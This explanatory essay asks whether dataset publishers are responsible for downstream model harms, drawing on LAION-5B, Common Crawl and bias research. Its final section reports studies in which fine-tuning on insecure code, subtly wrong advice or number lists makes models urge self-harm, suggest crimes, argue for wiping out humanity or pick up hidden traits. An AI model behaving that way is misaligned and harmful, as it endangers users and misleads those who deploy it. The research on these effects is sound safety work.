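# Can a data publisher be responsible for harms from unknown downstream models?

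## What is a data publisher, and what would it mean to hold one responsible?

A data publisher is a person or organisation that releases a dataset for others to use. The datasets discussed here are collections of text, images or recordings used to train AI models. A model is a program that adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so its behaviour depends heavily on which examples it was trained on. Universities, companies, charities and hobbyists all publish such datasets, many of them free to download, often without knowing who will use them or for what. Some of the resulting models treat certain people worse than others, give dangerous help or deceive their users.

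People disagree about whether a publisher is partly responsible for harm caused by models later trained on its data, and much of the disagreement is about how well the publisher could predict that harm. If a publisher could learn how later models would behave by screening its data before release, releasing harmful data would resemble selling a car with brakes that the seller knows are bad. But a model's behaviour also depends on other data and on training methods that somebody else picks, perhaps years later. If screening could reveal nothing about that behaviour, the publisher would be more like a paper mill whose paper ends up in a libellous book. Real datasets probably fall somewhere between these two cases, at different points for different kinds of harm.

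### Publisher, collector, host and developer

A data publisher is whoever decides to release a particular collection, in a particular form, to others, whether or not they charge for it or own its contents. A collector gathers the material, a hosting platform stores it and serves the downloads, and a downstream developer trains or adapts a model on data that someone else published. One organisation often fills several of these roles. Baack (2024) points out in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that many of the most popular filtered copies of the web come from groups that wanted to train their own model and published the data in the process.

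Different organisations filled these roles for LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image links with captions that the non-profit LAION released in 2022. Another organisation had crawled the web pages. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, hosts the dataset's main files, and a second host, The Eye, keeps backups. LAION does not own the pictures or the captions, and it distributes links to the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) note in *LAION-5B* that LAION has no control over the content at those links. Selecting, packaging and releasing the dataset is enough to make LAION its publisher.

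### From web page to app

LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned images, is in the middle of a chain that runs from a web archive to image-generating apps. The chain begins with Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has copied web pages into a public archive since 2008. Its formula for choosing pages favours sites that many other sites link to, and for most of that time its main users were researchers, not developers of image generators. LAION searched the archive for images with captions and kept a pair only if CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a text, scored it above a threshold. This removed about nine-tenths of 50 billion candidates. LAION could foresee the next step reasonably well, because the company Stability AI helped pay for the dataset and also donated computing power for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from typed descriptions. Stable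 Diffusion's developers, at the research group CompVis, chose to train it on the English-captioned part of LAION-5B and then on subsets of high-resolution and attractive images. They put the finished model online for anyone to download, so they could expect people to build apps with it but couldn't know every app in advance. The makers of apps such as Draw Things and DiffusionBee, which are listed on the model's download page, decided how to offer it to the public and were closest to its users.

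"Unknown downstream models" therefore covers quite different situations. Common Crawl's founder did not set it up to supply AI training, but the organization now knows about this use and describes its archive as the "most universally relied-upon resource" for language models in production. Its director told Baack that it was "sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". LAION knew at least one downstream model by name. Schuhmann and colleagues discuss Stable Diffusion in their LAION paper, and Stable Diffusion's README, in a copy on GitLink, includes thanks to LAION for its support. But LAION could not know about the many models that came afterwards.

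Schuhmann and colleagues warned against putting a model into production on the raw dataset, although they released it under a licence that permits commercial use. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* repeats the warning, describing the dataset as "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Each app's maker decided whether to include such mechanisms.

### Why one dataset ends up in so many models

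Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make its guesses slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adapts the base model to a task such as reading medical scans. Some developers have fine-tuned capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. A small dataset can therefore be a tiny fraction of the pretraining data but nearly all of the fine-tuning data.

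Before pretraining, the developer also chooses the data mix, which is how much of each source to train the model on. Leading companies increasingly keep their mixes private. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one in full. It lists the amounts in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
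|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers with typeset formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

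The developers cut the web text from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing poor pages and duplicates. They then trained many tiny models, each on a different mix of sources, and tested them on skills such as mathematics, coding and answering questions. From the results, they fitted formulas that predict test scores from the proportions of a mix, and chose the mix with the best predicted average, with a limit on how often any source could repeat. They ended up repeating the code until it took up three times its natural share, and using little more than half of the remaining web text.

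A publisher whose data goes into such a mix sets none of these numbers and may be several steps removed from the developer who does. The papers with formulas, for example, reached Olmo 3 through the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Developers who rely on a single dataset also make such choices. According to the entry *Stable Diffusion 2.1* in Microsoft's model catalogue, the developers of that later version of Stability AI's image generator filtered the LAION images with LAION's own detector for sexual content. They used a conservative setting, so the model learned from a narrower selection.

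Datasets are easy to copy, so one release can be used in any number of pretraining runs. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which draws on research by the journalist Alex Reisner, reports that Common Crawl's archives are in the training data of thousands of models. Other developers then fine-tune, merge or compress base models, and these descendants can carry traces of a dataset even if their developers never downloaded it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, represents these relations as family trees with a base model at each root.

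*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the finished model to "a blended soup" because one cannot easily tell what each ingredient did. In the paper's example, an app transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation pretrains the language model, and the app's developer fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. According to the paper, whoever makes a component in such a chain usually knows what went directly into it and perhaps one step further back, but not the whole history.

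It is harder still for a publisher to trace a dataset forward to its users, because most models don't disclose their training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 the platform held 810,087 datasets and 2.56 million models, but only 443,040 recorded links between a model and a dataset, so at most about 17% of the models can have named one. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, fear of copyright lawsuits is a common explanation for not disclosing training data.

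### Harm in the data and harm through a model

Harm in the data occurs whether or not anyone trains a model on it. For example, the links to images of child sexual abuse that investigators found in LAION-5B in 2023 harmed the children in those images. Harm through a model comes from how a trained model behaves. Stable Diffusion, for instance, often defaults to white and Western culture in its pictures, which CompVis connect with training images whose captions are mainly in English. A publisher can find harm in the data by inspecting the items, though this is laborious when there are billions of them. Harm through a model has to be forecast, because the behaviour does not exist until somebody trains the model. The same item can cause both kinds of harm. A photograph with a racist caption insults the person in it and may also train a model to repeat the insult.

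The Stable Diffusion default is an example of discriminatory behaviour, which means worse treatment, higher error rates or demeaning associations for some social groups. Unsafe behaviour covers other failures that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users, flattering them instead of correcting them (sycophancy) or helping with something dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The two categories can overlap, as when a medical chatbot gives bad advice mainly to women.

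Still, a publisher may find it easier to foresee discrimination than deception. Schuhmann and colleagues expected some discrimination because they knew their data came from the web, and they warned that the links between gender and occupation found there could lead to harmful outcomes for people a model was applied to. It is much less obvious what a publisher would look for in billions of web pages to foresee that a model will deceive.

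### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling a publisher responsible may only mean that its data helped produce the behaviour, which need not imply criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it. Even the causal claim is hard to establish for a model trained on a mix of datasets, because a dataset's presence in the mix does not show that the model would have behaved any better without it.

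A stronger charge is that the publisher deserves blame for something that has already gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this backward-looking responsibility with praise, punishment and desert. Philosophers dispute the exact conditions for blame, but what the publisher knew, or should have known, will usually matter a great deal.

Owing compensation in law is different from being to blame. Some legal rules make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. Conversely, a careless party may pay nothing because the victim cannot prove that the carelessness caused the loss, which is a realistic possibility when a model has thousands of sources.

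Finally, "responsible" can mean having a duty to act beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often speak of someone's "moral responsibility" when they mean a duty or obligation. A data publisher's duty might be to screen the data, remove some of it, warn users or restrict access. Such a duty is an upstream duty when the reason for it is harm that later users of the data may cause.

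The answer may be yes in one of these senses and no in another. A publisher might screen its data carefully, remove what it found and warn about the rest, but a developer might ignore the warnings and build a biased hiring tool. The publisher contributed causally, but it seems to have done its duty and probably deserves no blame. Whether it owes anyone money depends on local law. Another publisher might release a scraped collection without opening any of the files, and by luck nobody ever trains a model on it. There is then no harm from a model for the publisher to have contributed to or to compensate. But if publishers have a duty to screen their data, this one still failed to do so.

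## How far does a dataset's make-up decide whether models trained on it discriminate?

A publisher that screens a dataset for discrimination has to know which features of the data cause models to discriminate. The simplest is that some groups hardly appear. Training reduces a model's average error, and a group with 2% of the examples contributes only a small part of that average, so the model can do badly on the group while its average error stays low. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, give the example of soap. Image classifiers recognise a pump bottle as soap more readily than a bar, and they misidentify objects more often in pictures from countries with lower household incomes. A filter that discards text in a minority dialect can create a similar gap in a language dataset.

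Skewed labels can also cause a model to discriminate. Many datasets pair each item with a human judgement, such as whether a comment is toxic, and a model trained on the pairs will copy the annotators' prejudices. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, distinguish this label bias from sample bias, where every label may be correct but one group appears unusually often in toxic comments. The model then treats any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

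Deleting the words that name a group may not help, because other words can reveal the group. If someone removes "she" and "her" from a biography but leaves "mother", a model can still infer that the subject is a woman. Researchers call such words proxies.

Training can also exaggerate a pattern already in the data. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a dataset are women, and a model has to guess the gender of a nurse in a blurry photograph. Its best guess is always "woman", so it will call nearly all the nurses in such photographs women. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments with classifiers found this amplification mainly where a model could recognise a person's group more easily than the thing it was supposed to recognise. The paper also considers a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportion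 given by US labour statistics. Using that proportion in the training pictures isn't enough, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues know of no training method that gives the wanted result.

### Same data, different errors

Even a complete list of such features would not be enough to predict how a particular model behaves. Suppose two companies download the same dataset of past job applications, and each trains a model to identify qualified applicants. They use the same method, but each model starts from different random weights, so the finished models differ. Both companies test their models on the same 1,000 people.

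| | Errors in group A (800 people) | Errors in group B (200 people) | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 (10%) |

Both models are right 90% of the time, but Model 2 is wrong about group B six times as often as about group A. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. This is an example of underspecification, where the data and the goal of making few errors allow several solutions. Accidents of training determine which one the company gets, so nobody could tell from the applications alone. The make-up of the data still matters, because the problem is easy to miss when group B is small. If the groups were equally large, Model 2's accuracy would be 82.5%, compared with 90% for Model 1, and the company would probably notice.

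Yahia, Zhou and colleagues measured how large such accidents are in real language models in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). They used two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In each pair, one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it, for example by describing Italy as full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. A model with no preference scores 50%, and a higher score means it favours the stereotype more often. The researchers compared ten copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On CrowS-Pairs, the copies' overall scores lay within 3.94 percentage points of one another, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance were spread over 19.44 points.

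Some of that wide spread may be noise, since several bias types in these tests have fewer than 100 sentence pairs. Still, the data seems to determine a model's general level of stereotyping much more closely than its treatment of any one group. A developer can't solve this by picking a good seed, because the seeds that scored closest to 50% on one test were not the closest on the other.

### Predicting bias from the dataset

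*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that bias depends on the dataset. The study covers 131 CLIP-type models, the kind of image-text model that LAION used to choose its pictures, spanning 26 training datasets and 55 network designs.

A CLIP model turns every picture or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar things similar lists. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on these lists. Each test takes two sets of items, such as European American and African American names, and checks which set lies closer to pleasant words or pictures. An item's association is its average similarity to the pleasant items minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. The strength of the bias is then

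*d* = (mean association of the first set − mean association of the second set) ÷ standard deviation of the associations in both sets together.

A positive *d* means the model shares a bias psychologists have documented in people. *d* was positive in 79% of the 3,406 combinations of model and test.

To find out what drives *d*, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others fixed:

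*d* = β₀ + β₁ log(model size) + β₂ (architecture) + β₃ (dataset) + β₄ log(dataset size) + group terms + error.

The group terms give each kind of test its own starting level and its own effects of model size and dataset size. They are necessary because a test on faces and a test on names may give different values for the same model.

Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect. Ghate and colleagues compared each family of datasets with CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person". Models trained on LAION data had a *d* about 0.33 higher than models trained on CC12M. The difference was largest, at 0.61, for the DFN family, whose image-caption pairs a neural network had selected to make models more accurate. The differences for CommonPool and DataComp, which include versions filtered with simpler rules,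 were 0.40 and 0.36. Filtering for performance was therefore associated with more bias, and the researchers suspect that the filters' designers did not consider how fairly the selected data would represent different groups.

This is good evidence that datasets matter, but it is of limited use for forecasting. The regression includes tests of whether a model's associations are more positive for flowers than for insects, and for musical instruments than for weapons. These associations harm nobody, but the tests gave the largest values of *d*, so part of a dataset's coefficient may have nothing to do with people. The regression also compares named families of datasets without measuring what is in them, so the publisher of a new dataset has no coefficient to look up and would have to work out from the contents which family its data belongs to.

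*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured the contents of that dataset, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. The researchers used software to find people in its pictures and label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million of them. People labelled as men, as Black or as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected by chance. The researchers then counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular categories in the captions. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data.

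The method is simple, and a publisher could count the same things before release, at least for gender. Ethnicity is harder to count, because even two human annotators often disagreed about it. Girrbach and colleagues also explained bias in existing models, which is easier than forecasting it in models that don't exist yet. And the formula leaves 30–40% of the gender bias unexplained.

There is similar evidence for text. Yahia and colleagues compared how often the group words and stereotype words in their test sentences occurred together in the training data with how often they would if the words were unrelated. They then compared this association with the model's preference for each sentence pair. In both model families they examined, stronger associations went with stronger preferences from very early in training onward. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% or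 so of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The researchers conjecture that a model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns the rest of the language, by picking up which words go together.

A correlation between a dataset's make-up and a model's bias could have other causes, so it helps to change the data and measure the effect. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small training corpus was expanded by about 59% by adding a gender-flipped copy of every sentence that had a gendered word. Measured bias grew steadily during training on the original corpus but not on the balanced one. Adding the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the balance. Repeating the training with other seeds gave nearly the same results. However, the models were tiny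 by current standards, and gender is unusually easy to flip in English, whereas it isn't obvious what one would flip to balance a corpus for religion.

Cruder changes to the data have much less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models, each with a billion weights and trained on a different recipe of text. Removing Reddit from one recipe brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora gave no steady trend. The StereoSet score was 60.97% on the first corpus alone and 61.92% on the second alone, but 63.49% on a mixture with three-quarters of the second, so a publisher who expected the mixture to score between the two would have been wrong.

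Yahia and colleagues also tested filtering for quality, with more mixed results than for CLIP. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. On StereoSet, both scores rose, by 2.00 points and 1.00 point. Both CrowS-Pairs changes are smaller than the 3.94-point spread between seeds in the smaller models. Because they used only one seed for each recipe, some of the apparent effects of filtering may be due to chance.

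A dataset's make-up is statistically linked to bias in the models trained on it, but nobody has used that link to predict bias reliably. Biderman and colleagues conclude that attempts to make models fairer remain "empirical trial-and-error", because no theory connects a dataset's characteristics to a model's behaviour.

### What happens when a developer adapts the model

Nearly all these measurements concern models not yet adapted to a particular task. An AI system that rejects job applicants usually uses an adapted model, and for several years the best-known experiments suggested that adaptation mattered more than pretraining.

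In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for two tasks. One was to recognise a person's occupation from an online biography, using about 400,000 biographies from Common Crawl with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the pretrained model's word embeddings or ran an algorithm that removes gender associations. In some trials they skipped pretraining. If bias passed from the pretrained model to the finished one, these changes should have altered the finished model's bias, but they mostly didn't. However strong the debiasing was, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly when they were men as when they were women. The comment classifier improved a little in some trials,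 but not for the groups it treated worst.

In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's bias than the pretrained model's bias did. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A drop in the pretrained model's bias about nurses as large as the one the debiasing algorithm produced was associated with only a 0.5% change in that relative rate. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of this work with another model, BERT, and reached the same conclusion.

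Data publishers can still be responsible, because the biographies were themselves a dataset that other researchers had compiled. But the concern shifts towards publishers of small, task-specific datasets, who are in a better position to foresee harm than publishers of huge web archives. Someone who publishes biographies labelled by occupation can guess that people will train occupation classifiers on them, and can count how many of the surgeons are women.

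Imbalances in a dataset are easier to count than to correct, however. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the pretrained model's errors barely changed. They attribute this to the remaining biographies still using words in the same contexts. Baksi and colleagues had more success by removing proxies for gender. They searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies, and the pretrained model's gender gap shrank for every occupation.

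Pretraining did have some influence. Steed and colleagues found that RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and that deleting every comment that mentioned gay people or other such groups from the fine-tuning data did little to change these classifications. The same deletion fixed the problem in a model without pretraining. RoBERTa had presumably learned from the web that people use the word as an insult.

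Wang and Russakovsky got more encouraging results with images. They pretrained one model to tell men from women, so that it would be especially sensitive to gender, and pretrained others on less gendered tasks. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise features such as brown hair or bags under the eyes. The gendered model was no more biased than the others for seven of the eleven features. It was more biased for the remaining four, but more fine-tuning data could remove the difference. About 512 pictures were enough for earrings, while bags under the eyes took about 4,096.

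They also changed the mix of pictures. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A popular pretrained model, fine-tuned on photographs with the same proportion, had a false alarm rate for eyebags 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points with a slight loss. In a test on household objects from around the world, raising the share of geographically diverse pictures from 10% to 20% helped more than switching to a base model pretrained on diverse pictures.

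Wang and Russakovsky let fine-tuning change every weight in the model, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can do. Some developers change much less. Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers in two stages and adjusted only the final layer in the second. The classifiers had to tell water birds from land birds, and the land or water background stood in for a sensitive characteristic such as race. In each stage, they added a penalty for treating the two backgrounds differently and varied its strength. They defined equal treatment in three ways, one of which was equal false alarm rates.

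The second stage could undo the fairness that the first had imposed, but the stronger the penalty in the first stage, the more accuracy the final model lost for a given level of fairness. The type of penalty in the first stage also affected this trade-off more than the type in the second. An earlier developer's choices may therefore leave a later developer with poor options, even if those choices were meant to promote fairness. However, Hopkins and colleagues varied the training objective, so their experiment does not show that changing a published dataset would have the same effect.

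More recent experiments on chatbots and similar models show a larger role for pretraining. Developers often adapt these models by prompting, or writing instructions and examples without changing the model's weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure of gender bias before and after prompting, across 40 occupations. The results were strongly correlated, at 0.94 or higher for all four models. Bias before instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, was also correlated with bias afterwards.

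A high correlation means that the bias leans towards men or women in the same occupations as before, but its size can still change. In the largest model the researchers tested, the average difference between sentences with male and female pronouns fell from 22% to 10% when they gave the model instructions without examples. A publisher might therefore correctly predict which jobs a model will associate with men but misjudge the strength of the association by a factor of two.

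Yahia and colleagues likewise found that overall stereotype scores changed little after pretraining. But fine-tuning can add biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 had a total bias proportion of 35.8%, compared with 17.8% for its base model. Biases that scored as "deep" on the paper's scale were more often already present in the base model, while shallower ones more often came from fine-tuning.

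### Why the findings are compatible

These researchers seem to disagree about whether bias comes from pretraining data mostly because they examined models at different stages. Ghate and colleagues looked inside models straight after pretraining, when hardly any other data could have shaped them. Steed and colleagues looked at classifiers after fine-tuning on 100,000 or more labelled examples of the exact task, which could have changed the models' behaviour considerably. Prompting involves no further training, so what a model learned in pretraining probably remains. The original dataset's influence probably shrinks as a developer trains the model more, on data closer to the task, and with more of its weights free to change.

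They also used different tests. Ghate and colleagues never measured whether a model treated anyone unequally. The "downstream performance" in their title is accuracy on 35 image tasks. A model can associate a group with unpleasant words without making more mistakes about its members. Elsafoury and colleagues checked whether biased associations go with unequal error rates in three language models they had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Models with higher CrowS-Pairs scores had larger error gaps between groups, but models with stronger associations on SEAT, one of the tests that Ghate and colleagues adapted, had smaller gaps. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these mixed results are a good reason not to use an association score in place of a count of errors.

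A model's answers can also look fairer than its internal workings. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), the experimenters took questions about various professions and added a line in which the user mentioned, for instance, their gender or race. They compared how this changed the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise with how it changed the answer. They concluded that testing answers alone underestimates the model's internal associations. These associations might never affect anyone, or they might show up in a use the developer did not test.

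Even a direct count of errors depends on the test. Elsafoury and colleagues rewrote their test comments so that each group appeared in the same sentences. On the new comments, the gap between racial groups in how often the same RoBERTa model caught toxic comments fell from 12.7 percentage points to 1.1, while the gap between religious groups rose from 3.0 to 16.0.

### What a publisher can say and what only the developer can measure

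Before release, a publisher can report how many examples each group has, how often each group appears with each label, and which proxies remain after the obvious words are removed. If the dataset is too large to label in full, the publisher can label a sample. These counts help predict the direction of a model's bias. For example, the publisher of LAION-400M could have warned that image-text models trained on it would probably associate crime with men more than with women. Such predictions are less reliable if the dataset will be part of a large mix, since Yahia and colleagues found that mixtures don't simply average the biases of their parts.

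A publisher can also train a few small models on the data, using several random seeds, and publish the range of results for each group. If it filters the data to improve performance, it can do this before and after filtering. The results would show some of the differences that come from chance, but not how a much larger model will behave.

The publisher cannot predict the size of the error gap in a particular product, because the gap depends on the random seed, the other training data and how much the developer fine-tunes. For a hiring tool, it also depends on who applies and on the score below which the employer rejects people. The publisher of the biographies can warn that classifiers will probably misclassify women who are surgeons, but it cannot know how many a given employer's tool will misclassify. The tool's developer can measure the gap by running the finished model on labelled biographies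 like those of the employer's applicants and counting the errors for men and women separately.

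## Can data that looks harmless make a model behave unsafely?

A publisher worried about biased hiring tools can count the women among the surgeons in its data. It is harder to check data for the risk that a model will recommend crimes or deceive its users, because the training examples that cause this behavior need not mention crime or deception. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned models on data about one subject and found that the models misbehaved on others.

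### Flawed code and wrong answers

In the first of these experiments, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

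According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The rate also depended heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

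A careful reviewer could find the security flaws, although few would have guessed their effect on the model. Other errors are harder to find. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on AI-written advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any area caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer might need to be a doctor or a mechanic to spot it.

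Training on errors that aren't dangerous can also make a model behave unsafely. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The mildest mathematical errors led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions 4% of the time, and the worst errors over 60% of the time. The effect was larger when the original model had given the wrong answers a lower probability relative to the right ones.

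They then taught the model one false fact at a time, using 12 facts from current events. The more the true version still outranked the false one inside the model after training, the more the model misbehaved elsewhere (a correlation of 0.96, with one clear outlier). A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets. A publisher that can check whether a statement is true still can't check what an unknown model has already learned about it. An accurate news update might also conflict with what an older model has learned, though the experiment tested only false facts.

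### Preferences passed on through numbers

Expert reviewers would not help with subliminal learning, because the data contains no visible errors. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first described the effect, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model, built from the same base model, on the rest. The student often acquired the teacher's preference and named owls when asked about animals, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

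A fondness for owls is harmless, but other traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein credit Cloud and colleagues with showing that misalignment does. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters after training on a better teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The effect can also reach pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

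Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model. They argued mathematically that if both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves its weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models. It compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favored animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how much those students typically exceeded their own matched controls.

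| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore do not need to share a base model, but the effect is much stronger when they do. It sometimes crosses between architectures but still depends on them. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different model family than its teacher reached 9.5% accuracy at counting letters, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction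 to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce the shift, but part of that direction is specific to the model.

There are two apparent exceptions. Preferences have passed between model families through ordinary written answers, even after filtering, but Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often still find traces of the preference in that text. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the teacher scores text that the student writes during training. It passed on a preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for a shared base model. This method needs the teacher during training, so a published dataset alone could not have this effect.

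The choice of model therefore matters to a publisher of AI-written data. If the data came from a popular open model, many downstream developers will probably fine-tune the same one, and their models are the most likely to pick up its traits. The fine-tuning method also matters. Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, which is a common way to save computing power.

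Part of the effect comes from how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A publisher could count how often each number occurs, but could not tell from the counts which animal the numbers stood for.

### Defensible opinions

Accurate data can also have unwelcome effects. Betley and colleagues showed in December 2025 that training on an outdated classification of birds could change the identity a model seemed to adopt. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to answer numbers with city names. Its training data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the Nazi era unprompted.

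Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on subjects that a business might realistically use, such as economics, music and workplace policy. Each training set contained 50 to 200 answers. The researchers checked that the answers were factually defensible, except in one deliberately false set about food safety, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation. Right-leaning answers about economics moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left.

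Some of the changes were large. Graham and colleagues asked models leading questions about hard-right views and scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.09, and a model trained on 100 answers that favoured country music scored 0.65. But the model trained on right-leaning economics scored about as high on hard-left questions (0.31) as on hard-right ones (0.28), so training may partly have made it more willing to go along with leading questions of any kind. Training on 50 pieces of marketing for food supplements, all with research support for their claims, also lowered the model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.59.

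### Data written by people

AI models wrote most of the datasets described so far, often under instructions to be wrong or one-sided. People's mistakes are less uniform, and it isn't clear that they have the same effect.

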